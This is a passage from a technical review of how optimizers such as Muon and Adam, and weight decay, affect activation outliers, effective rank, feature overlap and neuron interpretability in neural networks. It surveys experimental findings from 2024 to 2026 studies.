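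Outliers can therefore be useful in a standard transformer, but some designs don't need them. Bobby He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by removing the standard normalization layers and compensating with smaller block outputs and a limit on attention scores. In models with 7 billion parameters, kurtosis stayed below 10, compared with more than 600 in the standard design, and the loss was the same. Both kinds of model used AdamW, so a coordinate-wise optimizer does not always produce extreme outliers.

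He and colleagues also derive a link between outliers and the spread of activation vectors. For n vectors with d coordinates, scaled so that the average squared coordinate is 1, the sum of squared dot products over all pairs of vectors (including each with itself) equals

n²d × kurtosis + a term for correlations between coordinates.

The left side is at least n²d² when all the vectors are identical, but only nd² when they are perpendicular and equally long. As the vectors become more alike, either the kurtosis or the correlations must increase. In models trained with AdamW, kurtosis rose and fell with the similarity between activations, but He and colleagues found that this relationship depends on the optimizer. This supports the view that architecture and data help create a large shared component, while Adam concentrates it in a few coordinates.

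### Weight decay and the size of outliers

Weight decay also controls how large these activations become. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) resumed training from a point near the peak in activation size. The median activation size kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent when the learning rate also fell. In separate runs with different decay settings, the peak size of massive activations was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay strength λ, so four times as much decay roughly halved the peak.

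Decay can shrink the largest coordinate without making the coordinates more even. McClendon and colleagues found that the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median can keep rising while the largest shrinks, because the median shrinks faster. In Kosson and colleagues' theory, the balance between growth and decay leads to the same λ^(−1/2) rule for the length of weight vectors under AdamW, so decay may be shrinking weights in general rather than outliers specifically.

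McClendon and colleagues also found that the raw gradient on the weights that produce large coordinates was far too weak to balance weight decay, but Adam's rescaling made it strong enough. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that large activations may help training by reducing the gradients that reach attention sinks. Many later positions send gradients back to a sink, and a large activation there shrinks those gradients as they pass through the normalization layer. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time, they found that this reduction depended on the token's overall activation size, not on any particular coordinate.

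The affected coordinates vary between training runs. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no overlap among their three largest sink coordinates. This comparison of finished models suggests that a coordinate's index has no fixed meaning, even if large coordinates serve the same purpose in every run.

Switching optimizers after pre-training seems to have little effect on established outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) fine-tuned language models on eight tasks and found lower activation kurtosis with Muon on four, slightly lower kurtosis with Adam on two, and almost no difference on the other two. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning an AdamW-trained vision model with Muon left large outliers. Penalizing the largest singular values of selected weight matrices reduced the outliers much more. McClendon and colleagues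 cite a 2025 pre-training experiment in which Park and colleagues replaced Adam with an optimizer meant to avoid privileged axes. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did not develop the usual outliers over a trillion tokens.

### Neural collapse with 29,233 classes

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) treated each possible next token as a class and looked for neural collapse in 230 language models trained on simple children's stories. The models had 3.4 to 205 million parameters and widths from 64 to 1,024. The data contained 29,233 different tokens, far too many to form a simplex in so few dimensions. Complete within-class collapse was also impossible, because the same context can be followed by different tokens.

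Wu and Papyan averaged the final-layer activations over all contexts followed by the same token, then centred these class means. Larger models and longer training reduced variation within classes and spread the class means more evenly over a sphere. The average cosine between means fell to about 0.001. This is weak evidence of an even arrangement, because centring alone forces the average close to zero when vectors have similar lengths. The cosines also varied more in larger models, which suggests that some pairs of tokens stayed unusually close. Wu and Papyan's distance-based measure is more informative, and it improved steadily with model size.

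Models trained with a weight decay of 0.1 showed more pronounced collapse properties, including more evenly spread class means, than models trained with 0.0005. This experiment varied regularization directly, but with only two settings it cannot show whether the effect continues at higher values. The output vectors did not become better aligned with the class means as the models grew, so the models developed only some of the properties of neural collapse.

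Models with more evenly spread means tended to predict better. To separate this from the effect of model size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of a two-layer model for one epoch with the weaker decay, changing only the order of the training data. Evenness on the sphere accounted for 49 percent of the variation in validation loss between the copies, compared with 22 percent for the similarity of the pairwise cosines. Wu and Papyan did not change the spread of the means directly, so the correlation does not show that spreading them further would improve predictions.

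## Comparisons of Muon and Adam: how many directions a network uses

Most of the language-model measurements so far concern token vectors and single coordinates of the activations. Muon usually updates only the hidden matrices, so that is where to look for its direct effects. In this section, spread means the effective rank of those matrices or of the activations they produce. Effective rank measures how many directions a network uses, not the angle between any two features.

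### Equal updates for unequal gradients

For a two-by-two gradient with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a gradient descent step has an effective rank barely above 1, while a Muon step has an effective rank of 2. Sign descent matches Muon here only because the gradient is diagonal. Sign descent steps can lose rank when the gradient is oriented differently, as the earlier rotation example showed.

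Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, connect this to how networks store facts. They treat a weight matrix as an associative memory that turns the vector for a question into the vector for its answer. In an example from the 2026 conference version, they use perpendicular directions to store two facts, that the capital of France is Paris and that the capital of Italy is Rome. The gradient is then diagonal, and its entries are proportional to how often each fact occurs. If the French fact is 100 times as common, the entries could be 10 and 0.1. Muon learns both facts at the same speed, while gradient descent with squared loss has learned only 4.5 percent of the Italian fact by the time it has learned 99 percent of the French one.

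Muon may use more directions than Adam, but it does not use them all equally. Although its updates are the same size in every direction, only some directions persist from step to step, so they build up to different strengths in the weight matrix. After 100 updates of size 1, a direction that Muon always pushed the same way has a strength of 100, while one that it pushed back and forth at random has a typical strength of 10. *NuMuon* (2026) tracked the stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) of weight matrices in language models. In models trained with Muon, the stable rank stayed at a small fraction of its maximum throughout training.

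### Rare facts

Wang and colleagues first tested which parts of a language model benefit from Muon. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on web text, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. The value and output matrices in attention determine what information moves between positions, while the feed-forward layers process each position separately.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss after 10,000 steps |
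|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Queries and keys | 3.893 |
| Values and attention outputs | 3.764 |
| Values, attention outputs and feed-forward layers | 3.586 |
| All of the above | 3.565 |

Training the query and key matrices with Adam instead of Muon preserved 94 percent of Muon's advantage. Parameter count does not explain this, since the query and key matrices have as many parameters as the value and attention output matrices. Earlier research had identified the value, output and feed-forward matrices as the main stores of facts, so the result fits the view that Muon's advantage comes mainly from how it trains the matrices that store facts.

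The singular-value spectra of these matrices were flatter with Muon than with Adam, on average over ten random seeds. Muon's spectra hardly varied between seeds, while Adam's varied more. But Wang and colleagues compared the models after equal numbers of steps, when the Muon models had a lower loss. In Singh's small transformers, Muon gave a higher effective rank than Adam at a fixed number of steps but a lower one at equal training loss. Some of the difference that Wang and colleagues measured could therefore be due to the Muon models being further along in training.

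One test of how well optimizers learn rare facts used invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. A few people appeared very often in the training data, and most appeared rarely. All the optimizers learned the facts about the frequent people almost perfectly. On the rare people, Muon was much more accurate than Adam, and SGD did worst. Using Muon only for the value, attention output and feed-forward weights gave most of the benefit, while using it only for the query and key weights gave little.

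Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a one-layer memory that stores K facts in perpendicular directions. Suppose a fifth of the facts account for 80 percent of the data, and one large update raises the probability of the best-learned answer to 1 − ε.

- With Muon, the worst-learned answer has almost the same probability.
- With gradient descent, the worst probability shrinks roughly like K^(−0.94), which is close to guessing among K answers.
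- With sign descent, the outcome depends on the vectors that represent the facts. If no two vectors use the same coordinates, learning can be as even as with Muon. For some vectors that share coordinates, the worst probability shrinks like K^(−0.3) or faster.

The last case is another example of how sign descent depends on the axes. The theorem assumes the facts are perpendicular, so it cannot show that Muon makes them perpendicular.

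### Wider layers and rare tokens

Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, measured how many directions the activations inside feed-forward layers fill as the layers get wider. They subtract the mean activation, find the variance λ along each principal component, and summarize the variances in two ways:

- Soft rank is the exponential of the entropy of the variances, after scaling them to sum to 1.
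- Hard rank is (Σλ)²/Σλ², the other version of effective rank from the first section.

The soft rank and hard rank can behave very differently. If one direction carries half the variance and 100 others share the rest equally, the soft rank is 20 and the hard rank is 3.96. If 200 directions share the rest instead, the soft rank rises to 28.3 but the hard rank only to 3.98, because the largest direction still carries half the variance.

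Jha and Reagen trained 160-million-parameter models on 3.15 billion tokens, with feed-forward layers from one to eight times as wide as the residual stream. They then fitted rank ∝ width^β, where β = 1 means that doubling the width doubles the rank. They sorted tokens by frequency into three groups, each making up about a third of the text. The comparison also included Dion, an optimizer that, like Muon, equalizes the singular values of its updates but can restrict each update to a fraction of the available directions.

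| Optimizer | Hard rank, common tokens | Hard rank, middle | Hard rank, rare tokens | Soft rank, rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Muon | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Dion, 1/2 of directions | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Dion, 1/16 of directions | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

For rare tokens, making the layer eight times as wide multiplies the hard rank by about 2.5 with AdamW and 8.3 with Muon. These figures are approximate, since the fitted curves explain 66 percent of the variation for AdamW and 81 percent for Muon. In 350-million-parameter models with four widths, the exponents were 0.39 for AdamW and 1.13 for Muon. An exponent measures how fast the rank grows with width, so it is not enough to determine which model has the higher rank at a given width.

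Changing the learning rate did not close the gap between AdamW and Muon on rare tokens. But equalizing the update is not enough to produce Muon's result, because Dion with a sixteenth of the directions did no better than AdamW on those tokens. Cutting the number of attention heads from 12 to 6 raised the rare-token exponent by 0.31 under AdamW and 0.37 under Muon, each more than half of the original gap between the two optimizers.

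Jha and Reagen also checked whether AdamW was merely slower by training it for 12,000 steps, which brought its loss close to that of the more restricted Dion after 6,000. Over all tokens, AdamW's hard-rank exponent had fallen from 0.29 to 0.03, while Dion's was 0.50. Models with nearly the same loss can therefore have quite different spectra. However, AdamW trained for twice as long as Dion, and the comparison doesn't show how AdamW and Muon differ at equal loss.

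### Robustness, transfer and margins

Using more directions could make a network's features more useful on new data. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* tests this with two image classifiers trained on ImageNet and two GPT-2-style language models with 124 and 354 million parameters. Each optimizer got the same training budget and the same hyperparameter search, and the main results are averages over three seeds.

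The robustness tests added noise, blur and other damage to images, and typing errors to text. Muon had the best average result for all four models, although SGD was slightly better for the ResNet-18 on blurred and digitally distorted images. The transfer tests trained new linear classifiers on the image models' frozen activations for four other tasks, and fine-tuned the language models on three sets of instructions. Muon matched or beat the alternatives every time. All the language models were fine-tuned with Adam, so the difference came from pre-training.

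The study also trained a probe on each layer to predict the correct class or token and measured its margin, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. In the final layer of the small vision transformer, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. Muon's lead over Adam is about 5 percent, much smaller than its lead in effective rank on the same model (6.9 with Muon, 1.9 with Adam).

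In the smaller GPT-2, effective rank averaged 16.0 across layers with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. The ten strongest directions held most of the energy with both optimizers, 83 percent with Muon and 86 percent with Adam. The measurement does not subtract the mean activation, so part of Adam's lower rank could come from a shared offset, as in the triangle example, or from a few outlier coordinates.

The optimizers can also reach different losses under matched budgets. A theorem in the paper compares them at equal training loss, for a linear classifier whose inputs combine a component shared by related classes with one unique to each class. In this setting, Muon's outputs have a larger average margin and a higher effective rank than Adam's. The experiments suggest that something similar happens in deep networks, but they do not establish that the higher rank causes the better transfer.

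Muon's advantage over Adam also varies between tasks. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) reports that a small language model kept a higher stable rank and reached a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, stable rank did not collapse with AdamW, which performed better than Muon. The authors present this reversal as a sign of the effect's direction, not as proof that language and vision differ. An AI system produced nearly all of the paper, including the experiments, and the human authors inspected the proofs and logs.

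### When equal learning hurts

Gradient descent tends to learn strong patterns before weak ones, so it passes through simple solutions on the way to complex ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* argues that Muon loses this simplicity bias because it learns all the patterns at once. In the paper's experiment on images of handwritten digits with a pixel that revealed the digit, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did and reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel.

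The pixel is a spurious feature, a clue that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Making it brighter reversed the result. SGD learns strong patterns before weak ones, so it learns a bright pixel early and a faint one late. Muon learns patterns more equally, which helps when the pixel is bright. Which optimizer relies more on spurious features therefore depends on the data.

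Another experiment shows that a higher effective rank can be a sign of memorization. A linear network was trained to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats through one shared hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. Networks trained with SGD and with an idealized Muon without momentum both fitted those 14. The SGD network also handled the other 35, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the minimum the task requires. The Muon network had a much higher effective rank and failed on many of the unseen combinations.

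A small transformer gave a similar result with full Muon. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could then count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but when trained with Muon it could not. These experiments mainly compare Muon with SGD, so they are weak evidence about how Muon differs from Adam. Adam also departs from gradient descent's bias toward strong directions, and in the pixel experiment SGD could outperform both Adam and Muon.

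### Why Muon can also recover a low-rank matrix

Muon's high rank in these experiments seems to conflict with Singh's matrix-sensing test, where Muon recovered a rank-3 matrix better than eight other optimizers. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, study a simpler problem that helps reconcile the results. They train two matrices so that their product matches a fully observed target.

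Once the matrices have lined up with the target, each singular direction becomes a separate problem with two numbers, p and q, whose product should equal the target strength s. Both numbers start at small positive values. At each step, Muon adds the step size η to both if pq is below s and subtracts η from both if pq is above s, so each direction stops growing once it reaches its target. In a direction where s is zero, p and q stay within about one step of zero. Muon can therefore produce a low-rank matrix if the target is low-rank.

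The learning rate matters because Muon's steps do not shrink near the target. With a constant rate, p and q keep jumping back and forth across it. Rhee and colleagues show that halving the rate at each step near the target makes them converge. Large steps are riskier in matrix sensing, where the measurements do not determine the whole matrix. If an early step adds strength in the wrong directions, that strength may remain if it does not affect the measurements. This is probably why Muon recovered the matrix poorly at the learning rate that fitted the measurements fastest.

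Singh also started from almost zero, so the spare directions were weak at first, whereas ordinary networks start with random matrices of high rank. The hidden matrix had exactly three directions to find, while language has many weak but real patterns, and a model that learns more of them should have a higher rank. Muon's lead in matrix sensing also depended on the data, disappearing once weak directions held a small share of the hidden matrix's energy.

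Beneventano and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for a single matrix that already fits its data. In an idealized model of how Muon keeps changing the matrix, each singular value shrinks at a rate that depends on the measurements. If values of 2 and 1 both shrink by 0.5, their ratio rises from 2 to 3, so the spectrum becomes steeper. If only the larger value shrinks, the spectrum becomes flatter. In this model, Muon therefore has no preference for high or low rank that holds for all data.

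### Weight decay's pull toward low rank

Weight decay can reduce the rank of attention layers trained with Muon or Adam. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) starts from the fact that attention uses the query and key matrices only as a product, and likewise the value and output matrices. For a given product, the smallest possible L2 penalty on the two factors is proportional to the product's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. This is the two-layer case of the earlier calculation about depth.

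The effect is clearest for squared loss with simple, uncorrelated inputs. A penalty of strength λ on the two factors subtracts λ from each singular value of their product, or sets the value to zero if it is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.5, values of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The same penalty on a single matrix divides all three values by 1.5, so the rank stays at 3. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that, under gradient flow with bounded weights, the L2 penalty on the factors approaches the nuclear-norm penalty exponentially fast, so it can begin to push the product toward low rank long before training ends.

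The theory requires extra assumptions to cover AdamW's decoupled decay, so they also tested AdamW directly. In language models with 125 million parameters and in a vision transformer, stronger decay on the attention matrices lowered the rank of both products. Rank here means the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95 percent of their total. Lower rank was not clearly better. With a decay of 0.1 on the feed-forward layers, perplexity was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 with an attention decay of 0.1, and 11.70 with 0.25. These differences are close to the measurement error.

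Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, repeated the rank measurement in larger models trained with AdamW. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the usual weight decay of 0.1 left the query–key and value–output products close to the highest rank that the heads allow. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the query–key rank but barely changed the value–output rank. In Llama-2-style models, the value–output rank stayed stable up to a decay of 1.0 and then collapsed, and performance fell with it. The low-rank effect is therefore real but may be weak at ordinary settings. The two studies differ in model size, architecture and training length, so it is unclear which difference explains the weaker effect at 0.1.

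No study has turned up that varies weight decay under both Muon and AdamW and compares the resulting ranks. Theory gives a reason not to assume that decay works the same way under Muon. If the largest singular value of a weight matrix is at most 1/λ, one step of Muon with decoupled decay can bring it to no more than

(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ.

Decay thus caps the singular values at 1/λ, which is 10 when λ is 0.1. In Rhee and colleagues' idealized problem, adding this decay would still let p and q reach any target below 1/λ², because Muon pushes weak and strong directions equally hard. Decay would therefore limit the strongest directions, whereas the nuclear-norm effect removes the weakest. In real training, noise makes the push on weak directions less consistent, so decay could still remove some of them. An experiment would have to show which effect is larger.

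### Flat spectra and overlapping features

A spectrum can become flatter without individual features overlapping any less. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and typically activate with strengths of 10 and 0.1. The effective rank of the activations is about 1. If a different optimizer makes the strengths equal, the effective rank rises to 2, but the features are still perpendicular. Muon could raise effective rank this way, by strengthening rare features without changing any angle. Features can also overlap completely in a flat spectrum, as the duplicated vectors in the first section did.

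Features can become easier to tell apart even as rank falls. In Han and colleagues' models, stronger weight decay lowered the rank of attention matrices, but linear classifiers usually became better at reading a text's topic and sentiment from the activations. The ranks were computed from weights, while the classifiers used activations, so neither measurement can substitute for the other.

No study found so far measures both effective rank and the overlap between identified features in matched Muon and Adam runs. Wang and colleagues measured angles between the vectors for 3,000 facts in Llama 3, and the averages were close to 90 degrees. They used this to support the assumption that facts are perpendicular, not to compare optimizers. Random vectors would give much the same result. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* reports cosines between the average input embeddings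 of image classes and between the embeddings of common tokens. The cosines show blocks of similar items, but the paper uses them to justify its model of the data and does not compare the overlaps that different optimizers produce.

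## Whether training choices make features easier to interpret

A network can be hard to understand even when its feature directions overlap little. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, but each neuron responds to both. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron without changing the overlap.

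Researchers who ask whether a network is interpretable may therefore mean different things:

- Single neurons may have one meaning each. Such neurons are monosemantic, while neurons with several unrelated meanings are polysemantic.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may recover meaningful directions from the activations, even if no single neuron is meaningful.
- The network may have small circuits. A circuit is the set of neurons and connections that a network uses for a particular task.

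Training can concentrate a model's circuits without making its neurons or SAE features more selective. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) found this in vision transformers whose training encouraged neighbouring units on an artificial grid to respond alike. At three strengths of this training, the average selectivity of the SAE features was 0.021, 0.021 and 0.026, and no feature scored above 0.5.

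In this section, spread refers to how much feature directions overlap. Most of the experiments measure interpretability but not overlap, so they can show that a training choice makes features easier to interpret, but not that it does so by reducing overlap.

### How even spread could help or hurt

Spreading feature directions out reduces interference if the number of features stays the same. This benefit can disappear if the training method also makes the network keep more features.

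Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and each feature is active in one of every 1,000 examples. If positive and negative overlaps are equally common, the typical interference is the square root of the product of the number of active features and the average squared overlap. With 2,000 features spread as evenly as possible, about two are active at once and the typical interference is 0.03. With 50,000 features spread as evenly as possible, about 50 are active at once and the typical interference is 0.22, which makes the readings about seven times as noisy.

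Spreading feature directions evenly can also hide how concepts relate. If the vectors for the months formed a simplex, every pair would have the same cosine, so the cosines could not show that March is closer to April than to October. In the small autoencoders, weight decay preserved clusters of related words.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of SAE makes its own assumptions about how a network arranges concepts, which limit the concepts it can detect. A training choice could therefore improve the results of one type of SAE by making the network better fit that SAE's assumptions, without making the network simpler in general.

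### Weight decay and SAEs in vision transformers

The most direct evidence on training choices comes from *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, a 2026 study of 64 small vision transformers trained with different settings to classify traffic signs. Weight decay affected the behaviour of their SAEs more than any other setting did.

In a further comparison that varied only weight decay, the SAEs' use of features changed sharply at a threshold near 0.01. They repeatedly used the same small set of features below that threshold and a diverse set above it.

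Across the 64 networks, SAEs with more monosemantic features and fewer dead features (ones that never activate) also had better cross-entropy recovery in deep layers. Cross-entropy recovery measures how much performance the network keeps when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. For example, if a network's loss is 0.5 normally, 4.5 without the layer's activations and 0.9 with the reconstruction, the SAE recovers 90 percent of the lost performance. The correlation suggests that the more interpretable SAEs also preserved more of the information that the networks used.

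The study attributes these effects to the geometry of the activations, but a more diverse set of SAE features does not imply lower overlap between the network's own features. At least three mechanisms could produce the same result:

- Without enough decay, a few strong directions may dominate the activations, so an SAE can reconstruct most of the signal with a few dictionary entries.
- Decay may remove weak features, as it did in the small autoencoders with independent features, leaving an easier set to recover.
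- Decay may shrink the activations. Halving every activation halves an SAE's L1 penalty but quarters its squared reconstruction error, so the sparsity penalty becomes relatively stronger. Rescaling the activations before training the SAE avoids this.

Measuring the spectrum and size of the activations on both sides of the threshold would help to separate these explanations.

The weight decay threshold of 0.01 also probably depends on the training setup. Under AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, Kosson and colleagues' formula implies that a decay of 0.01 takes about 50,000 steps to bring weight lengths close to equilibrium. Weaker decay could have the same effect with a higher learning rate or a longer run. If the threshold did apply to other networks, many language models would already be above it, since they are commonly trained with a decay of 0.1.

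In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on activations from five larger vision transformers, all using the same ImageNet images. Differences between the transformers accounted for most of the variation in SAE quality. However, the seven quality measures did not always agree, so a training choice that improves one may not improve the others.

### Neurons that share features by chance

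Polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough room for every feature. A common explanation for them is that the network has more features than neurons. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies how representing several features with one neuron can lower the loss when capacity is limited.

Shi and colleagues describe a second reason why one neuron can represent several features, which Lecomte and colleagues identified in simplified models with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can happen to favour the same neuron for several features, and regularization that encourages sparsity, or noise in the network, can then preserve that arrangement. Lecomte and colleagues also observed the effect in trained models.

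The effect of regularization depends on the penalty. The table compares a feature direction that uses one neuron with an equally long direction that uses two.

| Direction | Sum of squares (L2) | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Number of nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |

An L1 penalty is smaller for a direction aligned with one neuron than for a direction of the same length spread across several, so it tends to push each feature onto a single neuron, probably the one that had a small advantage at the start. The L2 penalty used in ordinary weight decay is the same for both directions.

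A simple calculation shows how often features would collide. If each of n features picks one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

n(n − 1)/(2m).

With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, this gives about 50 pairs. Bringing the expected number below one would take about 500,000 neurons, so adding neurons is an inefficient way to prevent collisions.

Training would remove some collisions. In the toy autoencoder with ReLU outputs, the loss pushes apart two features that use a neuron with the same sign, but does little to separate two that use it with opposite signs.

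An L1 penalty can therefore align features with neurons while still leaving some neurons with two meanings, so a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to determine how many features the network represents or how their directions are arranged.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

A stronger way to favour single neurons is to limit the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code. After each AdamW step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened this limit during training until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set three-quarters of the activations to zero at each point where they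 imposed activation sparsity.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues used 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping the loss on the task at or below a target. They removed a part by fixing its activation at its average value. They then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

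The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. Only some of the neurons and channels in the circuit kept the same meaning across all the training data.

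Another circuit counted how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Because the researchers had not yet seen this failure, predicting it is stronger evidence for their description of the circuit than plausibility alone.

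Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. When the total number of weights was fixed, making more of them zero produced smaller circuits but a higher loss. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller circuits and a lower loss, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce interpretable frontier models. For complex tasks, concepts in the sparse models could still be spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

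*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis from circuits to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers had an understandable role, but this was not true of ordinary models. The models compared included a sparse one and an ordinary one trained on the same kind of simple stories.

These experiments show that a training choice can make circuits much easier to understand, but not that more even spread is the reason. Limiting the number of nonzero weights favours directions along the neuron axes (last column of the table), but each of those directions may belong to one feature or be shared by two.

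### The 2026 case for single neurons

Several studies in 2026 concluded that neurons in ordinary models are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Some of the improvement came from measuring in a different place. A feed-forward layer expands the activation vector into many neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back into the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared measurements before and after that projection in Llama 3.1 8B.

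Arora and colleagues mainly tested subject–verb agreement, such as whether the model continues "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the most important neurons and fixed the others at their average values. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the layer's output coordinates, which earlier comparisons had used. With a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and the circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features.

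Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons work better because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives them a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such function. This explanation is about the architecture, so it would apply whichever optimizer trained the model.

In October, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata cautions that these figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as one job.

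Counting poles also changes what polysemanticity means. A neuron whose positive activations represent one feature and whose negative activations represent an unrelated one is polysemantic, but each of its poles can be monosemantic. The opposite-sign collisions in the toy model would therefore not lower this score.

How "one meaning" is defined matters just as much. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to an October 2026 news report by newsroomamerica.com. Cammarata argues that neurons often start with one meaning and acquire related ones later. In a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". These meanings look unrelated to someone who sees only the final neuron.

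People looking at the same neuron could disagree about whether such a chain counts as one meaning. Tests of what a neuron does depend less on that judgement. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in these blocks raised the loss by 2.9 percent. Most neurons had either one role or one role that mattered far more than the others. A judge model given written descriptions of the neurons could tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

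That result covers one model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number needed was about 20 times as high. A full explanation of one prediction therefore has to cover more neurons in larger models.

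*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B made the same contribution in two contexts with little in common, helping to produce the word "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper.

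A neuron that contributes only one concept at a time could still contribute different concepts in different contexts. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a circuit can be easy to interpret even if it contains many neurons.

Learned dictionaries still have advantages over neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward layer with a sparse dictionary. In late layers, about half of the active transcoder features closely matched single neurons. Neurons were about as monosemantic as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but did worse over a wider range of activations. Transcoders were also much better at detecting specific two-word phrases. Their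 best-matching feature fired on the target phrase for 75.6 percent of phrases, compared with almost none for neurons.

Neurons have practical uses despite these limits. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the selected neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

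The broader claim that networks are already easy to understand remains controversial. In the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Researchers can interpret a single neuron without being able to explain the larger computation it belongs to.

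These findings also don't show whether the optimizer or weight decay made the neurons readable, because Arora and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap studied finished models. Cammarata compared training runs but attributes the main improvement to architecture. Between 99 and 100 percent of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer became easy to interpret after changes that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. Retraining the original architecture still produced messy deep layers, so better measuring tools alone do not explain the difference.

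### Could Adam align features with neurons?

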